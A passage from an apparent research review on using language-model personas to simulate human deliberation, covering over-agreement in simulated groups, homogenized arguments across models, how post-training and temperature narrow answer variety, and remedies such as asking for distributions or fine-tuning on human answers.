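To test this, they replaced the briefings with articles about pasta, gardening and chess. GPT-5.1's hostility then fell by 0.75 points instead of rising, which supports the idea that political content triggers the reversal. Gemini's also fell by 0.75, over three times the change in real people after the whole event, even though the personas had read nothing relevant. The change from before to after a briefing therefore doesn't isolate the briefing's effect. Compared with the irrelevant articles, the political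 briefings raised hostility by 1.25 points in GPT-5.1 and lowered it by 0.61 in Gemini.

The results also depended on wording. When the questions named the other party instead of saying "those people", and the study left out independents, hostility rose by 0.24 in GPT-5.1 and fell by 0.34 in Gemini, which is close to the human result. When the questions named the persona's own party, hostility fell by 1.09 in GPT-5.1 and rose by 0.42 in Gemini. Wali and Tayyab conclude that Gemini follows a stereotype of loyalty to one's own party. This seems to conflict with the scale, because a rise would mean that Gemini's personas thought worse of their own side. Wali and Tayyab also concede that behaviour alone can't show whether the model uses a stereotype or has learned to associate certain answers with certain people.

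These models date from 2025 or earlier, and they only read the briefings, while the real participants also talked to one another. In an exploratory test, Wali and Tayyab also showed the personas their peers' responses. The rise in hostility among GPT-5.1's personas shrank to 0.17, but Gemini's overshoot grew from about 6.5 times the human change to 18 times.

### When simulated groups agree too much

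Two studies that recreated real discussions found that personas agreed more often than people did. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) recorded 697 groups of four Americans discussing topics such as whether euthanasia can be justified, then simulated the same people from their demographics, opening opinions and reasons. Opinions converged more strongly in the simulated groups than in the real ones. Further training on the human conversations reduced the difference, but the personas still did not revise their beliefs the way people did.

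*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) simulated 100 human groups that had worked on a logic puzzle. Of the 45 groups in which everyone had spoken, 51% reached full agreement, compared with 85% of their simulated counterparts when the model answered directly and 96% when it reasoned first. Agreement was a poor sign of accuracy. When Shao disguised the puzzle so that the model could not recognise it, 74% of the simulated groups agreed on a wrong answer when the model reasoned first.

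Other speakers mattered more here than in Jang and colleagues' debates. When the model answered directly, 87% of groups agreed if members could see one another's messages, compared with 31% if they could not. The type of question may explain the difference. Personas that share a model may each arrive independently at the side the model usually takes on a policy question, but they may need one another's messages to settle on the same answer to a puzzle with many possible wrong answers.

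Simulated groups can also agree too little. *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) restaged the jury from the film *12 Angry Men*, and 17 of 18 runs ended without a verdict. The simulated jurors spoke in "parallel monologues", and some falsely announced that the jury was unanimous. But the paper compares them with a screenplay, and real juries may behave differently.

### Panels of moral experts

Jang and colleagues studied citizens, mainly on policy questions, as did Wali and Tayyab. Nobody appears to have run a similar test with philosophers, clergy or a hospital ethics committee, recording participants' views before and after a discussion and comparing them with the personas' views. Outside ethics, *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs for Monetary Policy Decision* (2025) describes an attempt to simulate a real expert body, the committee that sets U.S. interest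 rates.

*Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025) is the closest work on moral experts. It used OpenAI's o3 model to simulate two six-member panels that chose a policy for allocating 32 ventilators among 58 patients. Both panels included a consequentialist, a virtue ethicist, a nurse and a disability-rights advocate. One also had a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist, who emphasises relationships and vulnerability, while the other had a Kantian and a legal adviser.

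Each panel gave four of its six votes to the same policy, which ranks patients by their chances of survival and breaks ties with a weighted lottery. But three of the four members who sat on both panels changed their votes. On the first panel, the consequentialist wanted to let doctors move ventilators from patients who were getting worse, and estimated that this would save six to nine more people. On the second, it decided that the damage to public trust, the legal risk and the harm to staff outweighed the extra lives.

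Zohny attributes such shifts to the new members' arguments. This may be right for the nurse and the consequentialist, since the legal adviser had warned about withdrawing treatment. But he ran each panel only once, with settings that let the answers vary, so the same panel might have voted differently on a second run. Zohny could address this with Jang and colleagues' controls, by repeating each debate several times and having every persona also write its arguments without seeing anyone else's. He notes that the shared majority could reflect the model's tendency to favour policies that seem fair and uncontroversial.

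A simulated group can also change in the same direction as real groups but for different reasons. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025), copies of the same model, without personas, discussed moral dilemmas in pairs and threes. All six models tested became more willing to harm one person directly to help several, as people do in groups. Earlier research found that human groups change because they pay more attention to consequences. The models instead gave less weight to moral rules or became more impartial between strangers and people close to them. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) had lay personas debate 131 everyday conflicts but included no matching human debates.

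Moral experts would be a harder test of simulated panels than citizens, because their commitments should make them change their minds for some reasons but not others. A rabbi may change his ruling when a colleague points out a precedent he had overlooked, but not because four other panelists disagree with him. A priest may accept a doctor's correction about a patient's prognosis without giving up the doctrine he applies to it. In Jang and colleagues' debates, whether personas changed position depended mostly on a reminder in the prompt. With a reminder, a simulated priest might keep to his doctrine as a real priest would, but also ignore the doctor's correction.

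### Surfacing arguments

Jang and colleagues are more hopeful about using simulated panels to find arguments. By the end of GPT-6-sol's debates, about three-quarters of the personas had given reasons for both sides. A policymaker could read these reasons before a real consultation, even if the personas' votes were a poor guide to public opinion. But Jang and colleagues could not test this use directly, because the surveys they used recorded opinions but not arguments.

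For a panel of philosophers and clergy, this would mean reading the discussion and ignoring the vote. Suppose a family is deciding whether to keep their father on a ventilator. A simulated priest might distinguish refusing a burdensome treatment from intending his death, and a simulated consequentialist might ask how much longer he would live and in what condition. The family can weigh both points without knowing how many real priests or philosophers would agree with them.

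They would still need to know whether the arguments belong to the traditions named. A family that wants to act as Catholics could be badly misled by a false claim about what Catholics hold. Sources also need checking, since Zohny found that his simulated care ethicist had cited studies inaccurately. A simulated panel may also leave out an argument that a real member would have thought decisive, and a reader can't tell from the transcript that it is missing.

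Researchers could test for both problems using cases where a real ethics committee recorded its arguments. They would count how many of those arguments the simulated panel raised, and ask members of each tradition whether they recognised the arguments made in its name. They should also ask one model, without personas, for the best arguments on every side. If its list covered the committee's arguments as well as the panel did, a user would gain little from simulating a debate.

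## Why different personas drift toward one voice

The personas in the Korean debates reached nearly the same majorities whether or not they heard one another, so their convergence came mostly from the model that generated them. Researchers have proposed several explanations for this convergence: post-training that rewards one kind of answer, stereotypes in the training text, persona profiles with too little detail, and models' tendency to give only the most likely answer. Models' verdicts and reasons also converge when they answer without personas.

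### High principles from every model

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg sorted moral reasoning into six stages. People at the lowest stages reason from punishment and self-interest, those in the middle from social expectations and rules, and those at stages 5 and 6 from abstract principles such as universal rights. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his wife. They prompted the models to answer directly, to reason step by step, and to answer as a moral philosopher. Another model then assigned each answer to a stage. About 86% of the answers were at stages 5 and 6, compared with about 20% of people. Only 10% were at stage 4, compared with about half of adults.

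The philosopher persona made little difference. The average stage of moral reasoning was 5.61 with it and 5.20 with no special instruction, and the differences among the three prompts were not statistically significant. The averages for the six dilemmas were also within a third of a stage of one another, whereas people often reason at different stages about different problems.

A stage describes the kind of reason someone gives, so two people at stage 5 can still disagree about stealing the drug. Arguing from principle suits a moral philosopher much better than it would suit a panel of simulated laypeople, but Kasat and colleagues did not test lay personas. The researchers attribute this style of argument to alignment training, the part of post-training meant to make models behave well. Their evidence is only correlational, since type of training had no significant effect of its own and they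 did not compare any models from before post-training.

### Fewer arguments in long essays

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays by five companies' models with 1,039 essays that people wrote for 195 online debates in The New York Times. It counted an essay's main argument as unique if no other essay in the same group made substantially the same one. By this measure, 65.3% of the human arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'.

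One debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models recommended keeping basic hygiene but giving up the anxious pursuit of sterility. Two of the nine human writers made that argument, while others wrote about religious purification or differences between cultures. Across the debates with two clear sides, the models took a strong stance 63.4% of the time, compared with 76.1% for people.

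The newspaper invited its contributors and probably wanted variety, so randomly chosen readers might have repeated one another more. This matters less for supporting arguments, because editors could hardly have selected those in advance. Among essays that shared a main argument, 41.0% of people's supporting arguments were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. The models tended to give general, hedged reasons, while people more often cited a particular case or a concrete proposal.

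### The Artificial Hivemind

The best-known claim that different models give similar answers comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). *Artificial Hivemind* compared the answers of 25 models to 100 open-ended requests, each answered 50 times per model, and measured how similar they were in meaning on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. In the paper's main example, metaphors about time fell into two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

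Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that Jiang and colleagues compared these figures with too weak a baseline, the similarity of answers to unrelated requests (about 0.11). Any two sensible answers to the same request will be more alike than that. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of them exceeded 0.8.

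The claim that the answers fall into two groups also failed. When Schaeffer and colleagues labelled 2,150 of the original answers about time, 90.2% compared it to a river, 3.3% compared it to weaving, and the rest used many rarer images. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so it made the models look more uniform than they usually are.

Some convergence remains after accounting for the critique. Pairs of answers in the original data exceeded a similarity of 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out that nobody had compared the models with people. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) have since done so in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, using 390 requests in 13 languages. The average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model, 0.750 between different models and 0.657 between different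 people. There were only about three human answers per request, but the difference between models and people was consistent across nearly all the languages.

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for single words instead of using similarity scores. When asked to name a tree, the models answered "oak" 95% of the time. Their answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with human data. The convergence is therefore real, but its size in moral advice is uncertain because none of these three comparisons used moral personas.

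### Post-training that rewards one kind of answer

During post-training, developers often score a model's answers and train it to earn a higher reward. To keep the model from changing too much, they subtract a penalty for leaving the original model. The training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(new model, original model),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities are from the original ones. It averages log(new probability / original probability) over the new model's answers, and is zero if nothing has changed.

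*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best solution. At that solution, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total. This requires reward − β × log(new probability / original probability) to be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

new probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward/β).

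The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results must still be scaled to add up to 100%. Physicists call this form the Boltzmann distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

Suppose a model originally gives one moral position 60% of the time and another 40%, and the first earns 1.5β more reward. Training then multiplies the ratio between them by exp(1.5), or about 4.48, which changes it from 60:40 to 269:40, or about 87% to 13%. If the developers halve β and leave the rewards alone, the difference in reward becomes three times the new β, and the split becomes about 97% to 3%. A modest preference in the scoring can therefore nearly eliminate a view that the original model gave 40% of the time.

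If both positions earned the same reward, the formula would leave the split at 60 to 40. But evidence suggests that common views earn more. Kim and colleagues tested two reward models, programs trained on human preferences to score answers. On human essays, one scored common arguments higher than unique ones in 75% of debates, and the other did so in 67%. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) also cites research in which raters tended to prefer answers that the original model was likely to give, even when the alternatives were equally correct.

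That preference for the familiar alone could enlarge a majority. Suppose the reward for an answer is β times the logarithm of its original probability. Then exp(reward/β) equals the original probability, so multiplying by it in the formula squares that probability. The 60–40 split becomes 36 to 16, or about 69% to 31%, although neither position has a better argument.

Even equal rewards may not protect a minority view in practice. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a model that cannot reproduce the ideal mixture exactly. When the penalty weight β is small, training can push such a model toward a few rewarded answers, because concentrating on them earns nearly full reward and incurs little penalty.

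### Where the variety disappears

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested models before and after post-training. They asked each model to choose among options with stated probabilities, such as 70% for one and 30% for the other, and repeated the request 200 times. The table shows the average error, the share of answers that would have to change to match the stated probabilities.

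| Model | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| OLMo-2 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

Extra training alone doesn't explain the increase. A version of Qwen2.5 trained further on code and other text, but not on following instructions, had an error of 0.17.

The reward formula explains only part of the drift. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers and receives no reward. That stage alone raised OLMo-2's error from 0.24 to 0.32, and Mistral's published post-training consisted mainly of it. In Parikh's census, it also produced the largest single shift toward the answers other models give. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares two related models. One lost 62% of the variety in its answers during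 supervised fine-tuning, possibly because its examples came from only two other models. The other lost 38% at that stage and narrowed most sharply during later preference training.

### Stereotypes in the training text

Post-training can only amplify tendencies a model already has, many of which come from its training text. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a love story about a nurse. By default, the model wrote about a female nurse in a relationship with a man. When the story began with a nurse "and his partner", the model sometimes changed the plot so the nurse was still a woman. Shi and Haupt suspected a similar association in their simulated philosophers of biology.

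Word frequency in the training text explains little of this convergence. Parikh found that models chose the most common word in only 14 of 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but it made up only four of 828 answers when models had to name a vegetable. If models had chosen words in proportion to their frequency, the favourite answer in each category would have averaged 12% of the total, but it averaged 63%. The training text makes some answers familiar, but something else must concentrate the choice so heavily on one of them.

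### Thin profiles

Persona descriptions must also include details that lead the model to give different answers. Park and colleagues' interviews supplied such details, but more realistic demographics alone are not enough. When Jang, Kim and Lee matched personas to actual survey respondents on race, sex, age, education, income and party, the error in the simulated opinions was 0.48, compared with 0.46 for personas not matched this way.

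A model that is given a writer's main argument must still choose the supporting arguments. Kim and colleagues gave models each human writer's main argument, biography and tone, and asked for an essay from that perspective. Among essays with the same main argument, the share of unique supporting arguments rose from 9.1% to 18.4% when one model wrote as different people, still less than half the human figure. A model told that a priest opposes assisted dying may therefore state his position but defend it with the reasons it usually gives.

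Different job titles don't guarantee different ideas. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026), groups of personas wrote research proposals. Groups of experts from different fields produced the equivalent of 4.65 distinct ideas per topic, compared with 8.08 for groups of early-career researchers who worked as equals. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference more to how the groups interacted than to the models. In another arrangement, where all members spoke as peers, senior personas produced more variety than junior ones.

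### Always taking the most likely answer

Shi and Haupt used a temperature of 0, which would turn the 87–13 split in the example above into 100–0. But raising the temperature often changes little. Jang, Kim and Lee set GPT-4o's temperature to 1 and asked the same persona the same survey question 50 times. In 57% of cases, the model gave the same answer every time.

Raising the temperature did little to even out the model's answers because its probabilities were extremely lopsided. In some of the tests with stated probabilities, the logarithm of the odds between the two most likely answers exceeded 14, which means odds of more than a million to one. Temperature divides this logarithm, so at 2, the highest setting available, 14 becomes 7 and the odds are still about 1,100 to one. Restoring a 70–30 split would require a temperature of nearly 17.

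Raising the temperature also can't restore a majority that post-training has reversed. Suppose the original split was 40–60 and the first position again earned 1.5β more reward. Post-training would change the split to about 75–25. A higher temperature moves this toward 50–50 but never back to 40–60. Drawing several answers at a high temperature therefore adds variety, but it reproduces the real disagreement only by luck.

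### Varied prompts and lists of answers

Varying the prompt works better than changing the temperature. Jang, Kim and Lee varied the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt. This reduced the error on 100 American survey questions from 0.46 to 0.36. The gaps between simulated Democrats and Republicans also moved closer to the real ones, and the correct side was more favourable on 76% of questions, up from 64%. Some of the added disagreement was therefore accurate, but much of the error remained.

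Users can also ask for a wide range of answers. When Kim and colleagues asked for essays that differed as much as possible, a typical model covered about half of the distinct arguments people had made. But 40 to 52% of the models' arguments matched nothing in the human essays. Some of these may be good arguments and useful to someone looking for ideas, but they don't show what real people think. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompts asking for originality made metaphors measurably more varied but did not significantly increase the number of distinct ideas.

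### Asking for the distribution

A model can often describe how a population's opinions divide, even when it fails to reproduce that division by simulating people one at a time. When Jang, Kim and Lee asked GPT-4o what share of Americans would choose each answer, its error was 0.22, less than half the error from simulating individuals. Asking for the shares was more accurate even on the 25 questions where GPT-4o estimated them worst. It was also more accurate for three smaller models on a different set of questions.

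This is the best-supported way to restore accurate disagreement without new human data, but it describes only groups. The model's estimates might correctly show that 40% of people oppose one policy and 30% oppose another without showing how many oppose both. An error of 0.22 is also still large. A user could not tell whether a description of a small, unsurveyed denomination was accurate.

A designer could use the reported shares to assign positions to a panel of personas. In the philosophers' survey, 56% opposed pushing the man off the footbridge and 22% favoured it, so a panel of ten might have six members against, two in favour and two who take neither side. Restating each persona's position would keep it from drifting, as it did in the Korean debates, but would also make it nearly immovable. The panel's verdicts would be divided about right, but the model would still supply the reasons.

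### A different model for each panel member

Using several models instead of one makes the simulated responses somewhat more varied. Davey and colleagues' similarity scores fell from 0.857 within a model to 0.750 between models, about half of the way to the human figure. The pooled varied essays from Kim and colleagues' five models covered 73.9% of the human arguments, compared with about half for one model. The pool included 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8% of those that a single person had made.

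Mixing models is less effective at reproducing how people disagree. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) compared 32 models with many human readers on three language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The models' split matched the human split only about as well as two to four randomly chosen people would. The paper estimates that adding more models of the same kind would hardly improve the match. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine models from seven families provided only about two independent votes on similar tasks.

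If five language models all call an act permissible, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among five independent advisers. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), models predicted which version of a product would do better in real trials. They agreed with one another three to four times more strongly than with the results, and a panel of different models did about as well as one model voting repeatedly.

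More disagreement isn't always an improvement. If 90% of rabbis would permit something, a panel of different models that splits evenly is more varied than one that unanimously permits it, but further from the rabbis' actual split. Li and colleagues show mathematically that a panel's members can become more different from one another while its overall split moves further from the human one. They also found that replacing one or two of the strongest models with less similar ones could improve both variety and accuracy, but they needed human answers to find those replacements.

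### Models before post-training

Using a base model, one that hasn't been post-trained, avoids much of the narrowing. The base models' errors in the table, about 0.2, are far below those of the post-trained models. But even the base models failed on the two hardest distributions, each with five options and unequal probabilities. The comparison covered only fairly small models and artificial tasks, so it doesn't show that base models reproduce real moral disagreement.

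GPT-3, which Argyle and colleagues used to simulate voters, was built before this kind of post-training became standard, and it still failed with voters who leaned toward neither party. A model without this post-training also retains the stereotypes in its training text, and it is harder to use because it continues a document instead of reliably following instructions. Using such a model restores variety, but no one has tested whether that variety is accurate for philosophers, clergy or laypeople.

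### Fine-tuning on human answers

Supervised fine-tuning can make a model's answers more varied if the examples come from many people. Suppose 60% of the examples say yes and 40% say no, and nothing in the prompts distinguishes the two groups. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each actual answer. The model minimises the average penalty by saying yes 60% of the time, so this training preserves the disagreement.

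Skobelev and colleagues used four small models and three large opinion surveys to measure how often two answers to the same question match. If people split 60–40 on a question, two of them give the same answer 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. If a model's answers split 87–13, two of them match about 77% of the time, or 1.5 times as often. Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. After fine-tuning on enough human answers, all four came close to 1, the human level, on every survey.

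A ratio of 1 means that the model shows the right amount of disagreement, but a model that reversed the 60–40 split would also score 1. Skobelev and colleagues prove that a model whose probabilities are close enough to the human ones must also have nearly the right amount of disagreement. But the right amount of disagreement doesn't guarantee the right probabilities, so researchers still need to check which answers the model gives for which personas. The kind of training may matter too, since Shi and Haupt's simulated philosophers became more alike after training on pairs of opposing stances.

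Fine-tuning on a representative set of human answers is the most promising way to restore the disagreement found among real people, provided the model then samples answers in proportion to their probabilities. National surveys supply thousands of answers from laypeople, but comparable records for rabbis or hospital chaplains are much scarcer. A model trained only on the verdicts of these groups would still need other data to learn their reasons.
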